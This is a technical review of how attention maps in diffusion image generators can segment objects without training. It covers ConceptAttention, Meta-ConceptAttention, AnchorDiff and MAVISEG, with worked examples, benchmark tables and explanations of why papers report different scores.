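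Suppose a dog is lying on a sofa, and a sofa patch scores 1 for "dog", 0.5 for "grass" and 0 for "sky". "Dog" gets a 0.51 share of the patch because neither "grass" nor "sky" fits it. If the user adds "sofa" and it scores 3, the share for "dog" falls to 0.11. On a dog patch where "sofa" scores 0, the share for "dog" falls only from 0.84 to 0.81. Words for other things in the picture are therefore good additions, but a word for something that looks like the object, such as "wolf", is a poor choice.

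This advice is hard to follow when a program must process many images with one fixed list. A list of all 20 PascalVOC classes, for example, includes "cat", "horse", "cow" and "sheep". These animals are probably absent from a photograph of a dog, but their concepts may compete with "dog" for the dog's patches.

### Averaging over shorter lists

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* proposes a correction for this, Meta-ConceptAttention, which averages a concept's share over many shorter versions of the list. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds to the payoff by joining a group of the others:

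φ_i = Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (d × C(d − 1, |S|))

Here d is the number of players, v(S) is the payoff of group S, and the sum runs over all groups without player i. C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. Dividing by it gives every group size the same total weight.

In Meta-ConceptAttention, the players are the listed concepts, and each patch has its own game. For the "dog" map, a group's payoff is the share that "dog" gets in a softmax over only that group's concepts and a fixed set of background words. The payoff is zero if the group doesn't contain "dog". The Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of the share for "dog" over all groups that contain it, including the full list.

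Suppose the main concepts are "dog", "wolf" and "cat", with scores of 3, 2.8 and 1.5, and the background words are "grass" and "sky", with scores of 1 and 0.

| Players listed with "dog" | Share for "dog" | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.84 | 1/3 |
| wolf | 0.50 | 1/6 |
| cat | 0.71 | 1/6 |
| wolf and cat | 0.45 | 1/3 |

The average is 0.63, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary map. It still depends on the list of concepts, but less. If "wolf" were not a player, the ordinary share would be 0.71 and the average 0.78, so adding "wolf" lowers the value by 0.26 in the ordinary map and by 0.15 in the corrected one.

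The method can also calculate how much each word lowers another's share. Adding "wolf" lowers the share for "dog" by 0.34 if "cat" is not on the list and by 0.26 if it is, an average of 0.30. The same calculation gives an average of 0.09 for "cat". Subtracting both averages from 0.84 gives 0.45, the share for "dog" on the full list. On a long list, this would show the user which words weaken a map most.

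The program stores the scores from the full list and recalculates only the softmax for each shorter list, so it doesn't have to run the generator again. The recalculation takes seconds on an Nvidia H100 for up to 24 concepts.

With this shortcut, the method corrects only one of the two causes of context dependence. The concept vectors always come from the full list, so if "wolf" changed the vector for "dog" through attention, the change remains even in the shares for lists without "wolf". To correct that too, the program would have to process the concept tokens again for every shorter list, though it could reuse the stored image patches.

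### Results with long lists

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* compared the two methods on FLUX.1 schnell, listing all 20 PascalVOC classes together, or 20 classes for photographs from the COCO dataset. Every list included the background words "background", "floor", "grass", "tree" and "sky".

| Photographs | ConceptAttention mIoU | Corrected mIoU | ConceptAttention mAP | Corrected mAP |
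|---|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC, one class | 64.5% | 76.8% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| PascalVOC, several classes | 47.6% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| COCO, one class | 65.6% | 72.0% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| COCO, several classes | 35.0% | 39.0% | 42.3% | 43.9% |

For photographs with one class, the correction raised mIoU by 12 points on PascalVOC and 6 on COCO, and mAP by 3 points on PascalVOC and 1 on COCO. It therefore helps mainly by making the mean a better threshold, and only slightly improves the ranking of the patches.

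In the paper's ablations, ConceptAttention's performance fell on average as the list of concepts grew, while the corrected version's stayed about level. The gap was larger when the concept tokens could not attend to each other. This suggests that competition in the softmax causes most of the decline, and that attention among the concepts partly offsets it.

The correction can't change which of the listed objects ranks highest in a patch, so the gains for photographs with several classes need a different explanation. If "dog" scores higher than "wolf", its average is also higher, because it gets the larger share in every matching pair of lists. The gains must come from how the objects rank against the five background words, or from averaging the raw scores over blocks before the softmax.

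The accuracy figures suggest that the background words are the cause. Accuracy on PascalVOC photographs with several classes rose from 61.2% to 80.3%, but accuracy in this test counts only pixels that belong to one of the listed objects. mIoU, which also penalises masks that spread into the background, rose by only 8 points. The correction probably recovers many object pixels that the ordinary maps label as background, while marking some real background as objects. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could average the raw scores first but keep the full list.

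The correction may make maps worse when the picture contains two similar objects. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" are the only players, a dog patch scores 3 for "dog" and 2.8 for "wolf", and a wolf patch scores the reverse. The ordinary map for "dog" gives the dog patch 0.50 and the wolf patch 0.41. The corrected map gives them 0.67 and 0.61, so the wolf becomes brighter and the contrast shrinks. This happens because half of each corrected value comes from a list without "wolf", where nothing competes with "dog" for the wolf patch.

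### Why look-alikes share a map

Concept leakage happens because look-alikes have similar attention outputs. Zhang and Zhang measured an average similarity of 67% between look-alikes, which is closer to the 79% within an object than to the 42% between object and background. The output for "apple" comes largely from apple patches, so a tomato in the same picture also scores high.

Adding "tomato" to the list of concepts reduces the spill, because the softmax can then assign most of the tomato's area to that word. Zhang and Zhang still found leakage between similar objects with a softmax over the words.

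Attention weights separate look-alikes better than attention outputs do, if the comparison uses all the weights that a patch gives to the other patches. The average similarity between two patches' weights was 22% within an object, 5% between look-alikes and 1% between object and background. Similarity within an object was almost five times that between look-alikes, compared with only 1.2 times for outputs.

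This is probably because patches attend mostly to their neighbours. An apple patch and a tomato patch may contain similar colours and textures, but they attend to different parts of the picture. The weights therefore distinguish the two objects largely by location rather than identity.

### How AnchorDiff confines a map to one object

AnchorDiff gets from a single starting patch to a full mask in six steps:

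1. Run the generator without concept tokens and store the attention weights between patches and the patches' attention outputs, halfway through generation. For a photograph, first run the sampling steps backwards from the picture towards noise, and use the halfway point of that process.
2. Run it again with concept tokens, average the concept's attention weights over all layers, and keep only the patch with the highest weight. This patch is the anchor.
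3. Compare the attention weights of every pair of patches, and link only the 2% of pairs with the most similar weights. This step is the gate.
4. Set the strength of each link to the cosine similarity between the two patches' attention outputs, then scale each patch's links so that they add up to one.
5. Give the anchor a value of 1 and all other patches 0, and let the value spread along the links for 160 steps.
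6. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and mark the patches above its mean.

If Ŵ is the table of scaled links and s is the list of patch values, each step of the spread is

s ← Ŵᵀs

Suppose the anchor is on a dog's head, and the picture's other three patches show the dog's body, a wolf and some grass. With the average output similarities, the links from the head have strengths of 1 to itself, 0.79 to the body, 0.67 to the wolf and 0.42 to the grass. Without the gate, scaling these to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.35, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.15, so after one step the wolf's weight is almost as high as the body's. If the gate removes the links to the wolf and the grass, the weights are 0.56 for the head, 0.44 for the body and zero for the other two.

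On a 64-by-64 grid, the gate keeps an average of about 82 of each patch's 4,096 links. It also removes most links within an object. The average strength of a link, counting removed links as zero, fell from 79% to 10% within an object and from 67% to 0.04% between look-alikes. The value therefore has to cross the object through many short connections, which helps explain why the method needs so many steps. After about 160 steps, the masks gradually get worse as more of the value spreads to other objects through the few remaining links.

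Removing the gate reduced mIoU on the look-alike test from 64.1% to 7.6% on SD3 and from 68.9% to 12.0% on SD3.5. Without the gate, there are links almost everywhere, so the value spreads over the whole picture and the result hardly depends on the anchor. Leaving out the output similarities lowered mIoU by only about one point on either model. The attention weights between patches account for nearly all of the separation between look-alikes, even though outputs make better maps in ConceptAttention.

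### The look-alike test

Zhang and Zhang made these measurements on their Multi-Concept Confusion Dataset, which they built to test for leakage. Its 1,272 images show look-alikes, such as an apple, a tomato and an orange, or a lion, a tiger and a leopard. Some images came from the web, and others from the generators FLUX.1-dev and Seedream. A vision-language model located each object, the segmentation model SAM2 drew its mask, and people checked the results.

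The test scores each object separately and ignores the background. It measures leakage with the non-target activation ratio (NAR), which is the share of the map's total score across the objects that falls on the wrong ones. If the scores for "dog" add up to 6 on the dog and 2 on the wolf, NAR is 2/8, or 25%. A uniform map would have a NAR of 50% if the two objects were the same size.

| Model | Method | mIoU | mAP | Accuracy | NAR |
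|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | ConceptAttention | 38.2% | 80.6% | 55.3% | 33.0% |
| SD3 | AnchorDiff | 64.1% | 87.3% | 86.2% | 16.9% |
| SD3.5 | ConceptAttention | 40.0% | 88.7% | 59.3% | 26.4% |
| SD3.5 | AnchorDiff | 68.9% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

AnchorDiff roughly halved the leakage on both models and raised mIoU by 26 to 29 points, but on SD3.5 its mAP was less than one point higher than ConceptAttention's. So on that model ConceptAttention ranks the right object above the look-alike almost as well as AnchorDiff does, and its masks are worse mainly because of the threshold.

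The mean is a poor threshold for this task because the background pulls it down. Suppose a dog and a wolf each cover 15% of a picture, and the map for "dog" is 0.5 on the dog, 0.4 on the wolf and 0.05 everywhere else. The mean is 0.17, so the mask includes both animals, and accuracy within them is only 50%. With a threshold of 0.45, the mask would include only the dog. Listing both words and assigning each patch to the word that scores higher there might also remove much of the error.

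NAR is biased toward maps with values close to zero outside the target. If a map gives the dog 0.5 and an equally large wolf 0.1, NAR is 17%. Adding 0.2 to both raises it to 30%, although the difference between the animals is the same. Softmax shares are never exactly zero, while AnchorDiff leaves patches at zero if its links do not reach them. This may explain some of AnchorDiff's advantage in NAR.

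Zhang and Zhang also compared layers for the graph on the same images they used for the final test. This may make AnchorDiff's scores slightly too high, but it can't explain most of the lead in mIoU, because even the second-best pair of layers reached 67.3% on SD3.5. The layers to use for reproducing the main score are 23 and 31, which match it, although the paper's description of the set-up lists layers 10 and 23.

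AnchorDiff also depends much less on background words. Adding them on ImageNet-Segmentation changed its mIoU by about 0.2 points on each model, compared with 14 to 17 points for ConceptAttention. On SD3.5, AnchorDiff reached 77.3% with only the object's name on the list, 5 points more than ConceptAttention with background words. But it needs a separate graph and spreading process, and the whole method takes about half a second per concept on an Nvidia RTX 4090.

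### Misplaced anchors and missed objects

About 10% of the anchors on the look-alike images were outside the right object. If the anchor for "dog" lands on a wolf, the gate helps keep the value there, which can produce a clean mask of the wrong animal. This mistake is harder to notice than a ConceptAttention map in which both animals are bright.

Misplaced anchors may account for much of AnchorDiff's remaining error. On SD3.5, 90.3% of the anchors were in the right object, and accuracy within the objects was 90.0%. The two figures would be this close if a well-placed anchor usually gave a nearly perfect mask and a misplaced one usually gave a mask of the look-alike.

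AnchorDiff can also miss part of what the word refers to. It has one anchor per concept, so if a picture contains two dogs far apart, the value may never reach the second. The same could happen when a fence or a person divides an object into two regions. ConceptAttention is better suited to these cases because it can match distant patches with similar content without a chain of links between them.

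Zhang and Zhang suggest using several anchors. It is hard to decide how many, since the second-highest peak for "dog" could be another dog or a wolf. One option is to accept an extra anchor only if "dog" scores higher there than its look-alikes, but this would make the map depend on the list again.

Absent concepts also remain a problem, because some patch always has the highest attention weight. AnchorDiff therefore finds an anchor for "wolf" even in a picture with only a dog. If that anchor is on the dog, the mask for "wolf" may outline the dog more neatly than ConceptAttention's would.

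## How well do the maps segment real images without training?

ConceptAttention had the highest scores in its original comparison on photographs with one main object. In crowded scenes with long lists of classes, it scores lower than a method based on CLIP. How well the maps appear to perform also depends on how much help they get in the test and on how well the researchers ran the rival methods.

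### What the original test measures

Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention on three sets of photographs: the 4,276 images of ImageNet-Segmentation, 930 PascalVOC images with a single annotated class, and a "multi-class" set of 1,449 PascalVOC images. They thresholded each map at its mean for the first two sets and assigned each patch its highest-scoring concept for the third.

The multi-class set is the whole PascalVOC validation set, in which *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* counts 927 images with one annotated class and only 522 with two to five. Yet ConceptAttention's mIoU fell from 76.5% on the single-class images to 51.4% on this set. If mIoU were a simple average over images, and the 927 images kept their score, the other 522 would have to average about 7% to account for the drop. A large part of the drop therefore probably comes from the change in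 scoring.

One likely change is in how mIoU treats the background. In its version of the single-object test, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* averages the IoU of the object and the IoU of the background. Under this rule, a mask that marks half the patches at random scores 31% if the object covers a fifth of the picture and 33% if it covers half. The weakest method in the comparison by Helbling and colleagues had an accuracy of 51.1% and an mIoU of 32.9%, which suggests that they used the same rule. If so, chance level for single-object mIoU is about 30%, not zero.

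The test also gives the program a lot of help. Besides the known classes and the background words, the original protocol gives the generator a prompt that names the classes, such as "a dog, a sofa", according to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. This prompt may also improve the maps, because it can affect the concept tokens through the image patches.

The labels are simple too, because each must fit in a single T5 token. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* applied this rule strictly and had to leave out 741 of the 4,276 ImageNet-Segmentation images and 27 of the 80 COCO object classes, including "hot dog".

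This help makes a large difference. On the Stable Diffusion 3 models, background words alone added 14 to 17 points of mIoU. When *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* used an empty prompt and listed all 20 PascalVOC classes for every photograph, ConceptAttention scored 64.5% on the single-class images instead of 76.5%. Other differences between the two implementations may explain part of this gap, but someone who doesn't know what is in a photograph should still expect a score closer to 64.5%.

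### Scores on the original benchmarks

The table shows the main single-object results from Helbling and colleagues.

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Seg. mIoU | ImageNet-Seg. mAP | PascalVOC mIoU | PascalVOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 schnell | 71.0% | 90.5% | 76.5% | 90.2% |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.4% | 86.1% | 64.3% | 88.9% |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 88.8% | 56.0% | 88.3% |
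| TransInterp | CLIP | 62.0% | 86.0% | 57.1% | 86.7% |
| Raw cross-attention | FLUX.1 schnell | 59.9% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 89.1% |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5% | 81.6% | 56.2% | 84.8% |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6% | 78.0% | 45.0% | 83.0% |

TransInterp and TextSpan make word maps from CLIP. TransInterp traces a match between image and text back through the network's layers, while TextSpan expresses the image patches in terms of text. DINO is a vision model trained on images without captions or labels. Its attention map shows what stands out in a photograph, but the user can't choose which object it highlights.

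DINO still scored less than two points below ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. Most of these photographs show one central object, so finding whatever stands out is almost enough to score well. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a map responds to the word.

On PascalVOC, ConceptAttention led DINO by 12 points of mIoU but only about one point of mAP. The two methods ranked the patches almost equally well, and most of ConceptAttention's mIoU lead came from the mean being a better threshold for its maps than for DINO's.

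The multi-class test is better at showing whether the word matters, at least for photographs with several objects, because the program has to tell them apart. Helbling and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 87.0% | 51.4% |
| TextSpan | 73.8% | 38.1% |
| Raw cross-attention on FLUX.1 | 79.5% | 27.0% |
| DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL | 62.9% | 11.0% |

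Accuracy is a poor measure of segmentation quality here. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* points out that all background words share one label on PascalVOC, so a sofa pixel classified as "grass" counts as correct if the sofa is unlabelled. Chakraborty and colleagues ran DAAM on the same photographs and got 63.9% accuracy but an mIoU of only 5.9%.

DAAM had a low mIoU, but its mAP in the same run was 75.7%, higher than ConceptAttention's 71.1%. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that each of DAAM's maps is informative by itself, but scores for different words are not comparable. Suppose the map for "dog" is 0.3 on the dog and 0.1 elsewhere, while the map for "grass" is 0.5 on the grass and 0.4 elsewhere. Each map scores its own concept's patches above the rest, but "grass" has the higher score everywhere, so every patch is labeled "grass".

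### Why papers disagree about the same method

Zhang and Zhang don't explain why their ImageNet-Segmentation score for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 differs by 24 points from the one in the ConceptAttention paper. The two papers' results for other methods may help explain the gap. All scores in this table are mIoU.

| Method | ImageNet-Seg., ConceptAttention paper | ImageNet-Seg., AnchorDiff paper | PascalVOC, ConceptAttention paper | PascalVOC, AnchorDiff paper |
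|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6% | 72.1% | 45.0% | 63.3% |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| GradCAM, CLIP | 40.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| TextSpan, CLIP | 54.5% | 61.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| DINO attention | 69.4% | 69.1% | 64.3% | 62.6% |

The CLIP methods have almost the same PascalVOC scores in both papers, so the scoring method was probably the same. If so, DAAM's 18-point gain on that benchmark must come from how the researchers ran DAAM.

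ImageNet-Segmentation seems to have a second problem. Between the two papers, GradCAM, which uses gradients to find the important patches, gained 11 points of mIoU there while its mAP fell by one point. Its maps ranked the patches about as well in both papers, so the difference more likely comes from the threshold or from how IoU was averaged. That can't fully explain the change for DAAM, because its mAP on Stable Diffusion 2 also rose, from 78.0% to 89.0%. The two papers must have tested noticeably different DAAM maps.

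DAAM's maps of a photograph can vary for many reasons. Tang and colleagues designed DAAM for pictures that the model generates from a known prompt. To use it on a photograph, a researcher has to write a prompt and choose how to add noise, and a poor choice could produce weak maps. The threshold matters less. In Tang and colleagues' tests on generated pictures, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 of the map's maximum lowered mIoU from 64.8% to 59.0%, a drop of 5.8 points, which is much smaller than 24 points.

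A third paper, *RefAM*, also lists 47.6% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2, but it copied its baseline scores from the ConceptAttention paper, so the matching number doesn't independently confirm that result.

ConceptAttention's lead on ImageNet-Segmentation is therefore uncertain. If the higher score for DAAM is right, DAAM on a U-Net from 2022 does slightly better than ConceptAttention on FLUX.1. Zhang and Zhang also report 73.2% for a version of DINOv2, the successor to DINO. The lead on PascalVOC is more certain, because ConceptAttention's 76.5% is 13 points above the higher DAAM score.

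Chakraborty and colleagues closely reproduced ConceptAttention's result on the multi-class set. Following the same protocol, they got an mIoU of 52.7%, compared with the original 51.4%. Their score for TextSpan was 43.4%, higher than the original 38.1%, which reduces ConceptAttention's lead from 13 points to 9.

### Crowded scenes and long class lists

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the maps on six benchmarks, before and after adding MAVISEG, their refinement method. These are the mIoU scores:

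| Benchmark | Classes | TextSpan | ConceptAttention | ConceptAttention with MAVISEG | Seg4Diff with MAVISEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC | 20 | 43.4% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 53.2% |
| Pascal-Context | 59 | 42.1% | 44.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| ADE20K | 150 | 32.4% | 22.2% | 24.6% | 37.3% |
| Cityscapes | 19 | 23.5% | 19.0% | 23.1% | 29.8% |
| COCO-Object | 80 | 30.8% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 35.6% |
| COCO-Stuff-27 | 27 | 27.0% | 30.8% | 35.7% | 33.8% |

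Without refinement, ConceptAttention was 10 points behind TextSpan on ADE20K and 4 to 5 points behind on Cityscapes. DiffSegmenter, which combines cross-attention and self-attention from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, was also slightly ahead of ConceptAttention on both datasets.

One possible reason is the length of the word list. ConceptAttention tends to get worse as the list grows, and the full ADE20K list has 150 classes. CLIP may also have an advantage here because it was trained to match images with their captions.

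This can't fully explain the result on Cityscapes, which has only 19 classes. Some of its class names, such as "traffic light", are longer than one token, and ConceptAttention is designed for single-token names. The coarse grid is another difficulty. Each patch covers 32 by 16 pixels of a 2,048 by 1,024 street photograph, so a distant pole can be narrower than one patch. But Seg4Diff reached 26.0% on the same grid, even without refinement, so the grid does not explain why ConceptAttention did worse.

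Some of the six benchmarks share images, so they are not independent tests. COCO-Object and COCO-Stuff-27 use the same 5,000 photographs with different class lists, and PascalVOC and Pascal-Context draw on the same pool of images. Cityscapes has only 500 test images, so its scores are the least certain.

### Adding visual prototypes

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the generator already contains much of the information needed for a better mask, and that current methods lose it by scoring each patch separately against a single word. MAVISEG is meant to recover this information without training or hand-drawn masks. It averages scores over three noise levels, compares patches with visual examples of each concept, and shares scores among similar patches.

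The visual examples take the form of prototypes. A prototype is an average feature vector for patches that probably show the concept. To make one for "horse", MAVISEG does the following:

1. Run ConceptAttention with the full class list on 300 unlabelled photographs that are not in the test set.
2. In each photograph, keep the 2% of patches with the highest scores for "horse", which is about 82 of 4,096.
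3. Scale the feature vectors of these patches to length one and average them over all the photographs.

Each patch in a new photograph then gets a second score for "horse", the dot product of its own feature vector and the prototype. If S is the table of word scores, X the table of patch features and Π the table of prototypes, the combined score is

S′ = g(S) + 0.5 g(XΠᵀ)

The function g puts the two kinds of score on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the typical gap between a patch's best and second-best concept.

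Suppose a patch on a horse has scaled word scores of 2.2 for "cow" and 2.0 for "horse", so the word scores alone give the wrong label. If the prototype scores are 1 for "cow" and 3 for "horse", the combined scores are 2.7 and 3.5, and the patch gets the right label.

The weak point is the second step, which keeps 2% of the patches even in photographs without a horse. The method has no labels to identify these photographs, so some patches of other things end up in the average and make the prototypes more alike. On PascalVOC, the average cosine similarity between two prototypes was 0.62 when the method kept 2% of the patches and 0.75 when it kept 20%.

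The photographs also need to resemble the ones the user wants to segment. When Chakraborty and colleagues built the PascalVOC prototypes from ADE20K photographs, they got only about 60% of the improvement that PascalVOC photographs gave. Some PascalVOC classes are rare or absent in ADE20K, so their prototypes consist largely of patches that show something else.

### Sharing scores between similar patches

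To fill in hollow objects, MAVISEG links each patch to the 60 patches with the most similar features, wherever they are in the picture. The strength of a link between patches p and q is

W = exp(−δ² / (σ_p σ_q))

Here δ is one minus the cosine similarity of their features, and σ_p is that distance from patch p to its seventh-closest match. Dividing by these local distances adjusts the links for how closely the features cluster in each part of the object.

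The method then updates the scores of all patches 30 times:

F ← 0.9 PF + 0.1 S′

F is the table of current scores, which starts as S′. P is the table of links between patches, scaled to account for how strongly each patch is linked overall. At each step, a patch gets most of its new score from the patches it is linked to and a small part from its own original score.

Suppose a patch in the middle of a dog scores 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "sofa", while the patches linked to it all score 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "sofa". If the link weights add up to one, the linked patches contribute 0.9 × 0.9 to the patch's new "dog" score, and its own old score contributes 0.1 × 0.4. The patch now scores 0.85 for "dog" and 0.15 for "sofa", so its label changes from "sofa" to "dog".

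AnchorDiff also spreads values along links, but it starts from a single patch and has to stop before too much of the value spreads outside the object. MAVISEG starts from every patch's scores and adds the original scores back at each step, so the scores converge. On a subset of 300 photographs, mIoU rose by 2.8 points, 1.7 of them in the first step, and did not change after step 30.

The links mostly connect patches of the same class. In a check of 101 photographs, 72% of a class's link strength went to patches of that class, about nine times what its area would predict. The other 28% can carry a wrong label across a boundary.

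The PascalVOC ablation shows what each step contributes:

| Steps added to ConceptAttention | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.7% | 71.1% |
| averaging over noise levels | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| prototypes | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| sharing scores | 56.4% | 75.5% |
| prototypes and sharing scores | 56.2% | 77.3% |
| all three | 57.4% | 77.7% |

Sharing scores accounts for most of the improvement in mIoU. Prototypes improve the ranking of the patches, but used alone they make the masks slightly worse. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend that, when speed matters, users keep both and drop the extra noise levels, which cause almost all of the added running time. If only the masks matter, sharing scores without prototypes is better because it has a slightly higher mIoU, adds only about 10 milliseconds and needs no collection of photographs.

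### What refinement can and cannot fix

Across the six benchmarks, MAVISEG raised ConceptAttention's mIoU by an average of 4.0 points and Seg4Diff's by 4.5. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the settings using the PascalVOC test images, which may slightly inflate the gains on that benchmark. The gains on the other five benchmarks, which used the same settings, are better evidence.

They also write that refinement helps most where the original maps are weakest. This was true in their comparison of individual blocks, but not across benchmarks. ConceptAttention gained 6.0 points on Pascal-Context, where it started at 44.6%, and only 2.4 on ADE20K, where it started at 22.2%.

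The shape of the object seems to matter more. On PascalVOC, IoU rose by 11 points for trains and 9 for buses, but by only 0.2 for bicycles and 1.0 for chairs, and it fell by 0.9 for potted plants. Bicycles, chairs and plants are thin or full of gaps, so they have little interior to fill. But sofas are solid, and they gained only 0.3 points. Perhaps the original maps often confuse sofas with chairs, so that sharing scores would spread the wrong name.

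The same limit may explain why MAVISEG helps so little on ADE20K. If most patches of a cupboard are labeled "wardrobe", sharing scores will give the remaining patches that label too. Even after refinement, ConceptAttention was 8 points behind TextSpan on ADE20K and slightly behind on Cityscapes. Seg4Diff with MAVISEG was ahead of TextSpan on both, so it is the better starting point for crowded scenes.

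### Comparison with other segmenters

Newer training-free methods have overtaken ConceptAttention on single-object photographs. AnchorDiff on SD3.5 reached an mIoU of 77.3% on ImageNet-Segmentation and 81.5% on PascalVOC, according to Zhang and Zhang. *RefAM* also reports beating ConceptAttention on both benchmarks. Zhang and Zhang also tested CLIP as RNN, a training-free method that doesn't use an image generator. It scored 71.0% on ImageNet-Segmentation, level with ConceptAttention's original score, and 70.8% on PascalVOC, 6 points below ConceptAttention's original score there.

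It is harder to say how far the maps are behind segmenters trained on masks, because these studies don't compare the two. Helbling and colleagues excluded SAM, a widely used segmentation model, because it was trained on a large dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues say training a segmentation system on top of CLIP improves accuracy, but compare their own results only with training-free methods.

Tang and colleagues compared DAAM with trained segmenters on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. DAAM scored 20 points of mIoU lower than models trained on COCO when the test covered only COCO's 80 classes. When the test had no such limit, DAAM scored 22 to 28 points higher, because the trained models could not label anything outside those classes. This advantage is probably smaller now, since some newer trained segmenters also accept any word.

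A trained segmenter is the sensible default for precisely outlining objects in photographs. When Zhang and Zhang needed reliable masks for their look-alike images, they used SAM2 and human checks rather than concept maps. *RefAM* similarly describes ConceptAttention as a way to study attention, not as a practical segmentation tool.

Concept maps are more useful for images the user is already generating than for photographs. The generator has already done most of the computation, and a rough region is often enough, for example to limit an edit to the sky or check whether a requested object is on the left or right. For a photograph, the user has to run a large image generator just to get the map, and MAVISEG's run on FLUX.1 used up to 36.9 GB of GPU memory.

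A map could also provide the starting point for a trained segmenter. SAM can outline an object from a single click, and the patch with the highest attention weight was inside the right object in about 90% of the look-alike cases. The click could be placed on that patch, and SAM would draw an outline much finer than the 16-pixel patches allow. A user would still have to check that the click is on the right object, because SAM would outline the wrong one just as precisely.

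## Do the maps work for phrases, actions and video?

ConceptAttention's benchmarks use nouns, most of them one token long, in still images. Researchers have segmented the objects that longer phrases refer to, but they used a different method of reading the model. On video, the maps locate objects moderately well but are worse at showing when an action happens.

### Why the tests use single-token nouns

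ConceptAttention uses one vector per concept, but a name that T5 splits into two tokens has two vectors. Helbling and colleagues give no rule for combining them and used shortened class names instead.

Adding the softmax shares of the words in a phrase would favour longer names. Suppose the list is "hot dog" and "grass", and the program treats "hot" and "dog" as separate concepts. A patch on the hot dog scores 2 for "hot", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "grass", so the two words get shares of 0.26 and 0.71, or 0.97 together. But on a grass patch with scores of 0, 0 and 1, they get 0.21 each, or 0.42 together, while a one-token name with a score of 0 in place of "hot dog" would get only 0.27.

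Averaging the two scores before the softmax removes this bias. "Hot dog" then gets 0.92 on the first patch and 0.27 on the second, but the average counts "hot" as much as "dog". A third option is to encode the whole phrase and keep only the vector for "dog", which already contains some information about "hot". Testing all three on names such as "traffic light" would show which works best.

The program can make a map for an attribute such as "red", which is a single token, but the benchmarks have no masks for colours. Multiplying the maps for "red" and "car" might distinguish a red car from a blue one next to it. This would probably fail for "the man in the red shirt", because the phrase refers to the whole man and only his shirt is red.

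Phrases that describe relations are harder to map. In a picture of two zebras, the left one may differ from the other only in position. Output maps give similar scores to patches with similar content, so the map for "the left zebra" would highlight both animals.

For abstract words, there are a few examples from attention weights. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) made weight maps from the video model Wan. The map for "cat" stayed on the cat, and the map for "car" followed the car through the clip. The map for "romantic" in "romantic kiss" was much more spread out. No single object in the picture is romantic, so the spread may be reasonable, but there is also no obvious mask to score the map against.

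### Finding the object that a phrase refers to

In referring image segmentation, a program outlines the one object that a phrase describes. *Early Semantic Grounding in Image Editing Models for Zero-Shot Referring Image Segmentation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses image-editing models for this, because a model has to find an object before removing it. The paper tests Step1X-Edit and FLUX.2-klein, a smaller relative of FLUX.2.

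These models process three kinds of tokens together: the instruction, the noisy patches of the new picture, and clean patches of the original photograph. The method uses the clean patches:

1. Turn the phrase into an instruction, such as "remove the child in the blue shirt". A tool that comes with Step1X-Edit rewrites unclear instructions.
2. Run only the first denoising step. For each clean patch, add up its attention weights on all the instruction tokens, over all blocks.
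3. Spread these values for one step along the attention weights between clean patches, as in the random walk of Erel and colleagues.
4. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Average the attention outputs of the patches above 0.8 to get a foreground prototype, and average those of all other patches to get a background prototype.
5. Enlarge the grid of outputs to the size of the photograph, and give each pixel the label of the more similar prototype.

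The second step avoids the problem of combining tokens, because the sum is the share of a patch's attention that goes to the whole instruction, however long it is.

The words affect the result only through the attention weights, which select the example patches. The method then compares patch outputs with prototypes, which are averages of other patch outputs, whereas ConceptAttention compares them with a word's output. In one photograph, the attention map covered only a child's blue shirt, but the prototypes recovered the whole child.

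He and colleagues conclude that the model has largely located the object before the picture visibly changes. They measured the distance between the outputs for the object and the background, relative to the variation within each. On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with short descriptions, the median was 0.40 near the start of denoising and 0.36 at the end for Step1X-Edit, and 0.32 and 0.34 for FLUX.2-klein.

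This early separation makes sense because the clean patches contain the whole photograph from the first step. It is also consistent with ConceptAttention working better on a half-noisy image, since FLUX.1 receives only the noisy version.

He and colleagues also used RefCOCO+, which excludes location words such as "left", and RefCOCOg, which has longer descriptions. The table gives results on the validation sets. Overall IoU (oIoU) divides the total overlap across all images by the total union, so large objects count more, while mIoU counts every example equally. HybridGL is an earlier method that combines SAM and CLIP.

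| Method | RefCOCO oIoU | RefCOCO mIoU | RefCOCO+ oIoU | RefCOCO+ mIoU | RefCOCOg oIoU | RefCOCOg mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step1X-Edit | 53.9% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 54.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 50.1% | 54.0% | 40.2% | 44.2% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| RefAM | 46.9% | 57.2% | 38.6% | 43.6% | 45.5% | 47.1% |
| HybridGL | 41.8% | 49.5% | 35.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 51.3% |

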